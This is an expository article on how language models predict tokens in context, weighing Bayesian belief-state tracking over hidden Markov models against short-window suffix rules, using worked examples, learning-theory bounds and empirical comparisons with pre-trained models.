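# Belief State or Recent Tokens: Tests of How Language Models Predict in Context

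## The two explanations and the terms they need

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) given the tokens before it. In-context prediction is the part of this skill that comes from the prompt. The model's probabilities improve as the prompt grows, although its weights stay the same. There are two possible explanations when a model's predictions are nearly optimal. The model may track a belief, which is a probability for each hidden condition the source of the tokens might be in, and revise it as each token arrives. Or it may apply a rule to the last few tokens and ignore the rest.

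Researchers study the question mostly with hidden Markov models (HMMs), which move randomly between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. Because researchers know the probabilities of the HMMs they build, they can use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief exactly, which nobody can do for natural text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary open-weight models only long strings of HMM output. On many of the HMMs, the models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum, most reliably where the HMM was fairly predictable and the influence of its past states faded quickly.

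Both explanations have experimental support. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on HMM output and found that a linear map recovers the correct beliefs from the networks' internal activity. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of pre-trained language models and concluded that the models rely on finite-window approximations, even on sources where a longer memory would lower the loss.

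### One source, two predictions

One example is a source with two states, A and B. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. In state A it emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are reversed. An observer who knows all these probabilities reads "aab" and wants to predict the next token.

Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability that the source was in state $s$ when it emitted token number $t$, given all the tokens up to and including that one. Let $T(s,s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $E(s,x)$ the probability that state $s$ emits token $x$. The belief update is

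$$b_t(s') = \frac{E(s',x_t)\,\sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,T(s,s')}{\sum_r E(r,x_t)\,\sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,T(s,r)}$$

The sum in the numerator carries the old belief forward through one possible change of state. The factor $E(s',x_t)$ then weighs each state by how well it explains the new token, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict, the observer carries the belief forward once more and averages over what each state would emit. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write this step for a similar source with three states:

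$$P(x_{t+1}=x \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{s,s'} b_t(s)\,T(s,s')\,E(s',x)$$

From an even prior, "aab" gives these figures:

| Tokens so far | Belief in A just before the latest token | Belief in A after it | Probability that "a" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| aa | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| aab | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Each "a" multiplies the odds on A by four and each "b" divides them by four. Between tokens, the chance of a switch moves the belief back towards 0.5, so older tokens affect it less. The final "b" lowers the belief in A from 0.84 to 0.56, which still favours A.

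Suppose a second observer keeps only the last token. Starting from an even belief, this observer sees "b" and ends with a belief in A of 0.20 and a probability of 0.36 that "a" comes next. The two observers therefore disagree about which token is more likely. A long run of "a" before the final "b" would raise the correct probability of "a" to 0.56, and a long run of "b" would lower it to 0.28, but the one-token rule gives 0.36 whenever the last token is "b".

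### What a belief state has to carry

The first observer is the optimal predictor for this source. It knows the source and applies Bayes' rule to the entire past, but it doesn't need to store that past because its current belief is enough. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state in general as a function of the history that gives the same expected value as the full history for any quantity that depends on future tokens. Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic. In an HMM, the list of state probabilities is a belief state because the past affects the future only through the current state.

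The definition covers the whole future, so it requires more than correct next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who reads "10" thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. In both cases the next token has even odds of being 0 or 1, but the token after it is certainly 0 after "01" and is 0 with probability one quarter after "10". Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities would confuse the two histories and predict worse one step later. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, describe the same requirement for any memory of fixed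 size. It has to support the current prediction and also remain a good starting point for later updates, because two histories that reach the same memory state will still share a state after any common continuation.

The two-state source hides this distinction because its probability of producing "a" next is 0.26 plus 0.48 times the belief in A, so either number can be calculated from the other. An experimenter who found such a number inside a network could not tell whether it represented a belief about the hidden state or a prediction of the next token. Distinguishing them requires a source like the one with the random bit.

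Papers also differ over which state the belief refers to. The figures above are for the state that emitted the latest token. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses the belief about the state that will emit the next token. After "aab", that belief is 0.55 rather than 0.56. The difference is much larger after "aa", where it is 0.84 rather than 0.92.

### Rules that use only the last few tokens

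A suffix rule is any rule that, once fixed, predicts the next token from the last k tokens alone. The oldest example is the n-gram table, which lists a next-token distribution for every possible string of k tokens. For the running example with k = 2, the ideal table gives "a" a probability of 0.70 after "aa", 0.54 after "ba", 0.46 after "ab" and 0.30 after "bb". (The meaning of n also varies. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention that an n-gram model uses the preceding n − 1 tokens, so a bigram model uses one. Dai and colleagues let n be the number of tokens the rule uses.) With a vocabulary of V tokens, the table has V^k rows, and most of those strings rarely occur.

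A soft n-gram replaces the table with fitted weights on features of the last n tokens. In its linear form, it adds up an amount for each position that depends on the token there. For the last two tokens of the running example, the rule starts from 0.50, adds 0.12 if the last token is "a" or subtracts 0.12 if it is "b", and does the same with 0.08 for the token before. This reproduces the four-row table above exactly.

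The additive form cannot match Bayes' rule with three tokens. Under Bayes' rule, changing the last token from "b" to "a" raises the probability of another "a" by 0.19 if the first two tokens are "aa" and by 0.28 if they are "ab", because new evidence changes the prediction more when the earlier evidence is mixed. An additive rule must raise the probability by the same amount in both cases. Dai and colleagues (2026) also fit a non-linear version with a separate feature for each possible string of n tokens. In its explicit form, this version again amounts to a smoothed table.

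The truncated filter is another suffix rule. It runs the belief update over only the last k tokens, starting from a default belief instead of the one the earlier tokens would have given. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) treats truncation this way, as a filter whose starting belief may be wrong, and bounds the resulting error by how quickly new tokens correct that belief. After "aab", with an even default, the filter gives a probability of 0.36 that the next token is "a" for k = 1, and 0.46 for k = 2. For k = 3 it uses the whole string and gives the correct probability, 0.53.

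The usual measure of such gaps is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a correct distribution p and a predicted distribution q, it is the sum over tokens of p log(p/q), which equals the expected extra log loss from predicting with q instead of p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. After "aab", the divergence is 0.062 nats for the one-token filter and about 0.010 nats for the two-token filter. The average divergence over contexts is the predictor's excess loss, the amount by which its cross-entropy exceeds the lowest value the source's randomness allows.

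The two explanations do not exclude each other, because the truncated filter fits both. It updates a belief about the hidden state by Bayes' rule, but it is also a suffix rule, since it uses only the last k tokens. Its outputs can also be identical to those of a lookup table. The two-state source spends equal time in each state in the long run, so a filter that starts with an even belief computes the exact probability of the next token given the last k. A table built from unlimited data would contain the same probabilities, and only the computation would distinguish the two.

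### Tracking a known source and learning an unknown one

The observer in the example knew the values 0.9 and 0.8 before seeing the first token. Similarly, a network trained on many sequences from one HMM can store the structure of the source in its weights, so that it only has to infer the current state from the prompt. Shai and colleagues distinguish learning the structure of the source from then working out which state it is in. The pre-trained models that Dai and colleagues tested had to do both within a single prompt, since they had no prior information about which HMM generated it. People use "in-context prediction" for either task, but evidence about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

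When a predictor must also learn which source it is observing, its ideal belief must cover the source's identity as well as its state. Riechers and colleagues study an extreme case in which a coin with an unknown bias produces each sequence. The coin never changes during the sequence, so a toss from a thousand steps ago is as informative as the latest one. The ideal predictor needs the total number of heads and tosses, and no short suffix of the sequence contains these counts.

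Suffix rules can also change with the prompt. Edelman and colleagues trained small networks on Markov chains, sources in which the latest token is the state, and drew new transition probabilities for every sequence. The networks learned to find earlier occurrences of the current token and count what followed them. In the prompt "aabbabaab", the three "b"s before the final one were followed by "a" twice and "b" once. Adding one imaginary observation for each token gives "a" an estimated probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The rule predicts from the last token alone, using counts from the whole prompt.

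*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same mechanism can also count partial matches, which contribute when exact matches are too rare to rely on. The mechanism compares the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens and gives each stretch a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching positions.

The soft n-gram of Dai and colleagues (2026) works in a similar way. At each position, it refits its weights by regression on the whole prompt so far, then applies them to the last n tokens. Dai and colleagues call the weights the "operator" and the result the "belief", though this belief consists of next-token scores and contains no probabilities of hidden states.

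A model that learns its source from the prompt may therefore be using a suffix rule even if it responds to a change in a distant token, because the change has altered the weights. If the model had learned its source before the prompt, the same response would be evidence against any suffix rule whose window excludes that token.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which a stack of layers reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, gives earlier positions weights that sum to one and takes a weighted sum of the information they supply. The second, a small feed-forward network called the MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final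 map turns the vector into next-token probabilities. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations.

This design does not fit the belief update well. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) stress in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that Bayesian updating is recursive, with each belief requiring the one before it, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Good prediction also does not require a transformer to store a belief, because attention can go back to old tokens whenever they matter. Teoh and colleagues note that next-token training by itself therefore does not guarantee a compact summary of the past at each position.

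### Outputs, contents and use

Saying that a model "tracks a belief" can mean that its outputs match those of the optimal predictor, that its activations contain the belief, or that it computes its outputs from that belief. X tests these claims separately on the same small transformers, because evidence for one does not establish the others.

Excess loss measures how well outputs match, and the truncated filter has already shown that using more than the last two tokens may reduce it only slightly. Researchers test what the activations contain by fitting a probe, a simple and usually linear map from the activations to a chosen quantity. A probe can succeed even if the network never computed that quantity. For example, a network might process the running example only by copying the last two tokens into its residual stream. The belief that those two tokens justify is a weighted sum of the copies,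 so a linear probe would recover it exactly. More generally, Emneby and colleagues point out that a quantity can be decodable even if the network doesn't use the direction that the probe found. Shai and colleagues noted that they had established that the beliefs were present but had not directly tested whether the networks used them to carry out Bayesian updating.

Showing that a network uses a belief requires an intervention, a change to the activations in the middle of a run. If the network computes its output from a belief in A of 0.56, then resetting that belief to 0.20 should move the probability of "a" from 0.53 to 0.36. Even a clean result would not show how long the memory is, because a truncated filter with a window of five tokens would respond in the same way. To find the window, an experimenter needs a matched-suffix pair, meaning two contexts that end in the same k tokens but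 call for different beliefs.

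## Why near-optimal accuracy does not reveal the method

Accuracy does not separate the two explanations on many sources, because rules with a short window predict not much worse than the optimal predictor. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved that the best rule on the last L tokens, which gives the true probabilities of what follows each string of L tokens, has an average excess loss of at most I/L. Here I is the mutual information between the past and the future of the sequence, which is the number of bits by which knowing the entire past reduces uncertainty about the entire future.

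In an HMM, the past affects the future only through the current state, so I is at most log₂ n, the number of bits needed to specify one of n states. With four states, I is at most 2 bits, so a window of 20 tokens keeps the excess loss to at most 0.1 bits per token. These bounds do not depend on the vocabulary size or on how fast the state changes.

### Where the bound comes from

The derivation is short for a stationary source, one whose statistics stay the same over time. Write $e_L$ for the excess loss of the best rule on the last L tokens:

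$$e_L = H(x_{t+1} \mid \text{last } L \text{ tokens}) - H(x_{t+1} \mid \text{entire past})$$

The entropy H is the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach using the information to the right of the bar. A predictor can always ignore an extra token, so $e_L$ never rises as L grows.

The losses at all window lengths also have a fixed total. Imagine a newcomer who knows the source but starts reading in the middle of a sequence, beside someone who has read everything. On the first token the newcomer has no context and loses $e_0$ bits more, on average, than the other reader. On the second token the newcomer has one token of context and loses $e_1$ more, and so on. Over the whole future, the newcomer's extra loss adds up to what the unread past would have revealed about that future, which is I:

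$$e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + \cdots = I$$

The L terms from $e_0$ to $e_{L-1}$ are all at least as large as $e_L$, so L times $e_L$ is at most I.

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* uses this sum to measure a source's memory. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, give a version for stationary HMMs, where the total is at most log n because the newcomer lacks only the hidden state at the starting point. The original proof by Sharan and colleagues also covers sources whose statistics drift. It divides the sequence into blocks of L tokens and applies the same argument within each block, so its guarantee holds on average over time.

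If the terms of a falling sequence have a finite sum, they must eventually shrink faster than 1/L. The bound is therefore often pessimistic. For the two-state source that produced "aab", the figures are:

| Tokens in the window | Excess loss of the best rule (bits) | Limit set by I/L (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | none |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

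Each additional token of context removes nearly two thirds of the remaining loss. The losses at all context lengths sum to about 0.14 bits, far below the 1-bit maximum for two hidden states.

### Sources that never forget

A short window can be enough for accurate prediction even when old tokens stay informative forever. Sharan and colleagues give the example of an HMM whose n states form a ring and emit a fixed sequence of n binary tokens over and over. A token from a million steps ago is as informative about the current position in the ring as a recent one. But prediction requires only that position, which takes log₂ n bits to specify, or 10 bits for a ring of 1,024 states. Unless the sequence is unusually repetitive, a window a few times longer than log₂ n tokens matches only one place in the ring, so it allows perfect prediction and older tokens add no further information.

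The same reasoning applies to any source with a limited I. A short-window rule either predicts the next token about as well as the optimal predictor or gives that token a lower probability than the optimal predictor does. In the second case, the token carries information about the older past, and it is now inside the window. Since the past holds only I bits about the future, the rule cannot keep doing worse than the optimal predictor indefinitely.

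Optimal prediction can require far more memory than I. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) treats capturing all of I as the minimum for a good predictor. Sharan and colleagues cite joint distributions of past and future for which the shortest sufficient summary of the past is exponentially longer than I. Perfect prediction of a source can therefore require an enormous belief state, even when a rule that uses only a short window predicts almost as well.

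No general guarantee can be much better than I/L. Sharan and colleagues prove that for any small ε and any large enough n, there is an HMM with n states on which every rule needs at least c·log n/ε tokens to get its excess loss below ε, where c is a fixed constant. More computing power does not reduce the number of tokens needed below this bound.

They also describe a simpler source that emits a run of random bits and then repeats the first few. Suppose it emits 95 fresh bits, copies the first 5, and starts again, and every predictor knows the current position in this cycle. A window of 94 tokens is too short to include the original of a copied bit, so the best rule on that window loses one bit at 5 positions in every 100, an average of 0.05 bits per token. Past and future share at most 5 bits of information, so the theorem limits the average loss to 5/94, or about 0.053 bits per token, which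 is only slightly above the actual loss.

### How fast old evidence fades

The truncated filter also leads to this conclusion, since its error depends on how quickly new tokens correct its default belief. For the two-state source, this correction can be measured in the log odds on state A. If one filter starts from the correct belief and another from the default, and both process the same tokens, each token shifts their log odds by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The chance that the source switches state then pulls both towards even odds and shrinks the gap by at least a fifth. After ten tokens, at most 11% of the original gap remains.

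This argument relies on the state changes to erase the past. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that informative tokens can do the job alone, whatever the state changes are like. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an HMM in which an agent's actions influence the state. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the hidden states and observations follow an HMM.) Their condition is observability. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, assume the same condition in their analysis of transformers on HMMs. It requires some γ > 0 such that, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the hidden state,

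$$\lVert \mathbb{T}b - \mathbb{T}b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbb{T}b$ is the distribution of the token that a state drawn from b would emit, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The condition requires different beliefs to give clearly different token distributions. The two-state source satisfies it with γ = 0.6, the difference between the probabilities of "a" in its two states.

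For a source with S states, Golowich and colleagues show that a filter started from a uniform belief is, after t tokens, at an expected distance of at most $S(1-\gamma^4)^t$ from the correct belief. With γ = 0.6 and two states, this guarantees a distance below 0.1 after 22 tokens. (The largest possible distance is 2.)

Part of their analysis recovers the I/L bound. They use KL divergence to measure the gap between the correct belief and the truncated filter's belief. On average, a state change cannot widen this gap, and a new token narrows it by exactly the divergence between the two predictions of that token, which is the filter's excess loss at that step. If the filter starts from a uniform belief, the gap is at most log S, so its total excess loss is also at most log S on average. This argument proves only a slow decline in excess loss. Proving the geometric rate requires observability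 and a longer argument.

The extra assumption of observability also leads to a stronger conclusion. Sharan and colleagues bound the error in the next token's probabilities but leave open whether the underlying belief is right. Under observability, the belief also converges to the correct one, so a network that runs a truncated filter with a long enough window would contain nearly the correct belief as well as produce nearly the correct outputs.

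*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) later extended the result to default beliefs other than the uniform one, provided that the default does not underrate any state by more than a fixed factor. The required window grows with the logarithm of that factor. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) extended the result to sources with very many states whose transition matrix has a low rank d. With a suitable default belief, the window required for these sources depends on d instead of the number of states.

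Hao and colleagues use the low-rank version to construct a transformer that predicts from a fixed window of L tokens. Its truncation error falls in proportion to $d\,e^{-\gamma^4 L}$. The construction proves that a transformer can nearly match the optimal predictor with a suffix rule, but it does not prove that training would find this solution.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, point out that observability can hold only if the vocabulary has at least as many tokens as there are hidden states. The ring of 1,024 states with binary output therefore isn't observable, although the I/L bound still covers it. Hao and colleagues relax the requirement by letting a short block of consecutive tokens, instead of one token, distinguish the beliefs. Dobson and colleagues also show that forgetting can take time proportional to the number of states if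 the condition measures distance by the square root of summed squares instead of by summed absolute differences.

### What an accuracy score can rule out

Suppose a suffix rule has excess loss e on some source, and a model's excess loss is close to e. The model might be using the suffix rule, but it might also be tracking a belief through the entire past, with slightly wrong transition probabilities or rounded beliefs. The loss alone is therefore not enough to tell which method the model uses.

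On any source with a finite I, for every m above zero, the best suffix rule with a window of I/m tokens has an excess loss of at most m. Only exactly optimal prediction could therefore exclude all suffix rules, and only if contexts are unlimited. In a prompt of 500 tokens, a rule with a 500-token window has access to everything the optimal predictor has.

The two explanations are also not the only possible ones. Dobson and colleagues construct a near-optimal planner that keeps recent observations and a running estimate of how long ago one of them revealed the state. The planner does not store the exact belief or require old evidence to lose relevance quickly.

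A low excess loss can still rule out short windows. No fixed rule on the last L tokens can have an excess loss below $e_L$, so a model that clearly beats $e_L$ must be using information from earlier tokens. In the two-state source, a model with an excess loss of 0.002 bits cannot be relying on only the last three tokens but could be relying on only the last four. As L grows, the difference between the best L-token rule and the optimal predictor soon becomes hard to measure. With four tokens, even if both are tested on the same text, it would take roughly 8,000 tokens for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

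Near-optimal accuracy is even weaker evidence of the method when a model has to learn its source from the prompt. Sharan and colleagues show that the excess loss of any rule that uses only the last L tokens equals $e_L$, the loss from ignoring older tokens, plus the loss from estimating the L-token probabilities imperfectly. A short window with good estimates can therefore have the same excess loss as a long window with poor ones. A model that beats a particular n-gram baseline may simply have estimated the probabilities better.

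### Averages hide rare positions

All of this concerns average loss, which does not show where errors occur. An average excess loss of 0.05 bits may mean a small error everywhere or a complete failure at one position in twenty. In the source that copies 5 of every 95 bits, the best rule that uses only the last 94 tokens matches the optimal predictor at 95 positions in each cycle and does no better than chance at the other 5. Measuring loss only on the copied bits would quickly distinguish the two predictors.

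Sharan and colleagues suggest reading their theorem as a negative result about average error for natural language, where no single short segment conveys the main message of a narrative. A model can do well on that metric while ignoring long-range dependence, which makes it a poor guide for training and evaluation. Their proposed alternatives include scoring a model only at chosen positions, much as a question-answering task does, and giving more credit for less common tokens, since average error heavily rewards guessing words like "a" and "the". They think a similar bound may also hold for reweighted scores. They do not object to average error in financial forecasting or text recognition.

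The equivalence argument therefore applies only to overall accuracy. Predictions in carefully chosen contexts, such as pairs that end in the same tokens but differ earlier, might still distinguish a rule that uses only the most recent tokens from a belief based on the entire past.

### How much data a suffix rule needs

Every source has a best rule for predicting from the last L tokens, but a model also has to learn it. For a vocabulary of four tokens and a window of 20, a table of that rule has 4²⁰ rows, about a trillion. Sharan and colleagues prove that simply counting strings achieves small average error on HMM output, but their guarantee requires a sequence whose length is exponential in the window. A pre-trained model that comes close to the optimum after reading a few thousand tokens from an unfamiliar HMM cannot have filled in a table of this size, which seems to be a strong objection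 to the suffix explanation.

Results on the best possible learning rate strengthen the objection. For HMMs with a fixed number of states and tokens, Han and colleagues show that the excess loss of the best learner falls in proportion to (log N)/N after N tokens. Their learner averages over the possible sequences of hidden states. The earlier guarantee, based on Markov tables, falls only as 1/log N. At 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, the two rates are about 0.007 and 0.14. The n-gram baseline of Dai and colleagues (2025) is further handicapped because it assigns equal probabilities to all tokens after any context it has not yet seen.

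But the objection applies to tables, and a suffix rule does not have to be a table. A linear soft n-gram like those Dai and colleagues (2026) fitted needs one weight for each combination of position, context token and predicted token. With a vocabulary of four tokens and a window of 20, that is 320 weights. The additive form reduces accuracy, but the reduction can be small. On the two-state source, the best additive rule on three tokens has an excess loss of about 0.005 bits, compared with 0.004 for the ideal three-token table and 0.011 for the ideal two-token table.

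A truncated filter needs even fewer parameters, only the transition and emission probabilities, which total 32 numbers for four states and four tokens regardless of window length. Fast learning from a prompt is therefore evidence that a model generalises to strings it has not seen, but it does not show how many past tokens the model uses.

Sharan and colleagues show that, under a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles, no efficient algorithm can predict well on some families of HMMs without about as much data as the table needs. This limit would apply to efficient learners that track beliefs as well as to those that count strings. The sample-size objection is also much weaker for small networks trained at length on one HMM, like those of Shai and colleagues, because they can learn their rule from far more data than a single prompt contains.

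### When past and future share ever more information

The bound is useful only if I is finite and small. When I is infinite, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* shows that the excess loss of the best rule on L tokens falls no faster than 1/L and may fall much more slowly. A source with unknown parameters can behave this way, since each new token may improve the estimate of those parameters.

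Natural text seems to behave this way too. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between adjacent blocks of text in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, using the probabilities that large language models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, assign to the text. The mutual information kept growing as a power of the block length, $L^\beta$, across thousands of tokens. The exponent is uncertain, and the earlier estimates they review range from about 0.5, on sequences of up to 100 characters, to 0.95, which they consider likely to be too high. They expect their own method to err on the low side.

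The exponent β strongly affects how fast suffix rules improve as their window grows. If the entropy of a block follows the same power law, the excess loss of the best rule on L tokens falls as $L^{\beta-1}$. Halving that loss takes a window four times as long when β = 0.5, but about a million times as long when β = 0.95. With β that high, an excess loss near zero would be strong evidence that a model uses distant context, but not that it stores what it has read as a belief. However, nobody can measure excess loss directly on natural text, because the optimal predictor is unknown.

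## Comparing model outputs with candidate algorithms

A model's predictions contain more information than its accuracy score. A researcher can run several candidate algorithms on the same sequences and check which one assigns the same probabilities as the model, even where the model is wrong. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) compared two such algorithms with networks that learn artificial languages from examples. One counts n-grams in the prompt, and the other uses the Baum-Welch algorithm to fit a hidden-state model to the prompt and then predicts from that model. Both learn only from the current prompt, whereas a trained network can also use what the languages it saw in training had in common.

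### Near-optimal accuracy from a prompt alone

Dai and colleagues (2025) raised the question for pre-trained language models. They drew 4,096 sequences from each of 234 HMM settings with 2 to 64 hidden states, and gave Qwen and Llama models 4 to 2,048 tokens of context. The tokens were arbitrary letters. In a smaller test, digits and punctuation marks gave similar final accuracy.

The experiments varied how random the HMMs were and how quickly a past hidden state lost its influence. That speed depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, because the influence is multiplied by λ₂ at each step. This eigenvalue is 0.8 for the two-state source that produced "aab". In the experiments it ranged from 0.5, where the influence falls below 1% after seven steps, to 0.99, where this takes about 460 steps.

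A model counted as having converged if its accuracy was within 0.025 of a reference predictor's accuracy and at least 95% of that accuracy. Convergence was less reliable outside the predictable, fast-forgetting HMMs. With 16 states, a gap remained at 2,048 tokens when the transitions were close to completely random or when λ₂ was 0.95. The number of states did not affect the speed of convergence if the randomness, as a share of its maximum, stayed the same.

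Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to limits that affect even the best methods. The reference predictor also did poorly on these sources. It barely beat guessing when randomness was near its maximum, and on one source with λ₂ = 0.99 it needed 512 tokens to reach its best performance. But these limits do not explain why a model does worse than the reference predictor. The predictor is given the HMM's probabilities, while the model has to learn them. Learning takes longer when the state changes slowly, because the prompt then contains fewer independent visits to each state. A model that used only recent tokens would also fall short of the reference on slow sources, so the gap could have either cause.

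The reference is also slightly suboptimal. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the single most likely sequence of hidden states, then predicts as if the last state in that sequence were certain. After "aab", the most likely sequence is A, A, A, so the reference gives "a" a probability of 0.74 instead of the correct 0.53. It still picks the most likely next token here, but a predictor that averages over the possible states can be more accurate overall.

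One baseline in Dai and colleagues (2025), a truncated filter given the true probabilities, bears directly on whether models use a belief or a suffix rule. On HMMs with eight states and eight tokens, a filter that used only the latest token came close to the Viterbi reference when the hidden state quickly lost its dependence on earlier states. As Dai and colleagues observe, one token of context is therefore nearly enough in the conditions where language models converge most reliably.

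The method was also tested on animal behaviour. Given more than 1,000 past trials, a language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy, against 82.2% for a hidden-state model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. On a harder task with rats, more context improved the language model's predictions only a little, and a specialised model did much better. Nobody knows the optimal predictor of a mouse's choices, so these results cannot show how close to optimal the language model came.

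### Distance to each candidate

The follow-up by Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the models' full probability distributions with a new reference, the exact belief update using the HMM's true probabilities. They tested 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 HMM settings, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. Every HMM had four hidden states and two, four or eight possible tokens.

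Their measure was the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q is

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_x \left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The predictions after "aab" show how it can disagree with accuracy:

| Predictor | Probability of "a" | Token it picks | Distance from the optimal prediction |
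|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.53 | a | 0 |
| Viterbi reference | 0.74 | a | 0.16 |
| Two-token filter | 0.46 | b | 0.05 |
| One-token filter | 0.36 | b | 0.12 |

Both filters pick the wrong token, yet their probabilities are closer to the correct ones than the Viterbi reference's.

The candidates had to learn from the prompt, as the models did. Baum-Welch starts from a random guess at the HMM's probabilities, infers which states probably produced the prompt, re-estimates the probabilities from that inference, and repeats. Spectral methods count single tokens, pairs and triples, and turn the counts into one matrix per token. They update a belief-like vector by multiplying it by the matrix for each new token, and never estimate the HMM's probabilities. The remaining candidates were the linear and non-linear soft n-grams, with windows of up to six tokens.

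In most settings the models' predictions approached the optimal ones as the context grew, most consistently for the Qwen models. No candidate matched the models in every setting and at every context length. Most of the n-gram methods improved steadily with context, much as the models did, but a linear version that learned by gradient descent on squared error remained less accurate. The accuracy of the spectral methods tended to dip before rising at longer contexts. Baum-Welch was accurate after very few tokens, when the language models were not, so Dai and colleagues (2026) ruled it out.

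The mismatch counts against a language model that estimates the source as quickly as Baum-Welch did in the 2026 experiments, but a model could estimate it more slowly and still track a belief. Baum-Welch itself predicts by the ordinary belief update once it has its estimates. It also received the correct number of hidden states, which the language models did not, and its performance depends heavily on the set-up. In the 2025 experiments it learned slowly and unreliably and the language models beat it, whereas in 2026, with ten random restarts and only four states, it learned faster than they did.

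The spectral methods also update a belief-like vector recursively and learn slowly. Dai and colleagues (2025) derived a guarantee for them, but it requires at least as many tokens as hidden states, so it does not cover the settings with two tokens and four states. A poor match with these methods is weak evidence against belief tracking in general. The candidate algorithms included no belief tracker that learns as quickly as the models do, and no truncated filter that learns its probabilities from the prompt.

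Many of the 75 settings also can't show how much context a model uses. In 27 of them, earlier tokens don't help predict the next one if the source is known, because either the next state is equally likely to be any of the four or every state emits all tokens equally often. In 12 more, the hidden state never changes, so counting how often each token appears in the prompt is enough to predict the next one. On these 39 settings, good candidate algorithms differ mainly in how quickly they learn a fixed set of token frequencies.

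Two of the other settings are more informative. One is a belief-dominated source, where the state changes slowly (λ₂ = 0.9) and the tokens are noisy, so predicting well requires evidence from many steps back. The other is an observation-dominated source, where the state changes quickly (λ₂ = 0.5) and the latest token nearly reveals it. On the observation-dominated source, the bigram, spectral and linear n-gram methods all reached the optimum by token 1,024. On the belief-dominated source, the language model matched the linear n-gram's performance by token 64, while the bigram and spectral methods still lagged at token 4,096. The model was therefore doing more than a bigram table can, which is consistent with a soft n-gram but also with a belief tracker that was still learning the source. Dai and colleagues (2026) used the output comparison only to narrow the set of candidate algorithms. They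 base their case for finite windows on a small transformer they trained and on experiments with the models' activations.

Some of the models' errors fit neither explanation. The OLMo models performed worse beyond about 1,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B's performance dropped sharply at 4,096, although any method that learns from the prompt should benefit from more data. When an HMM kept producing the same token, most models failed to keep predicting it, though a belief tracker or a suffix rule would easily do so. Dai and colleagues (2026) suspect that this failure is a side effect of training on natural language, and they left the case out of their analysis.

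### Choosing the best rule after the fact

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), an earlier study of ordinary text, shows how much a comparison depends on the freedom given to the candidates. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The candidates were rules based on counts from the training data, so the study concerned what the network had learned in training rather than from a prompt. For each of up to seven recent tokens, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. With seven tokens, this gives 378 distinct rules.

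For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's and checked whether both favoured the same next token. On about 22,000 tokens from unseen stories, the results for windows of up to seven tokens were:

| Rules available | Agreement with the network's top choice |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest recent string found in the training data | 56.7% |
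| Any unbroken string of recent tokens | 65.6% |
| The same, but the rule may drop tokens | 71.1% |
| The same, but it may also allow any token in some positions | 78.0% |

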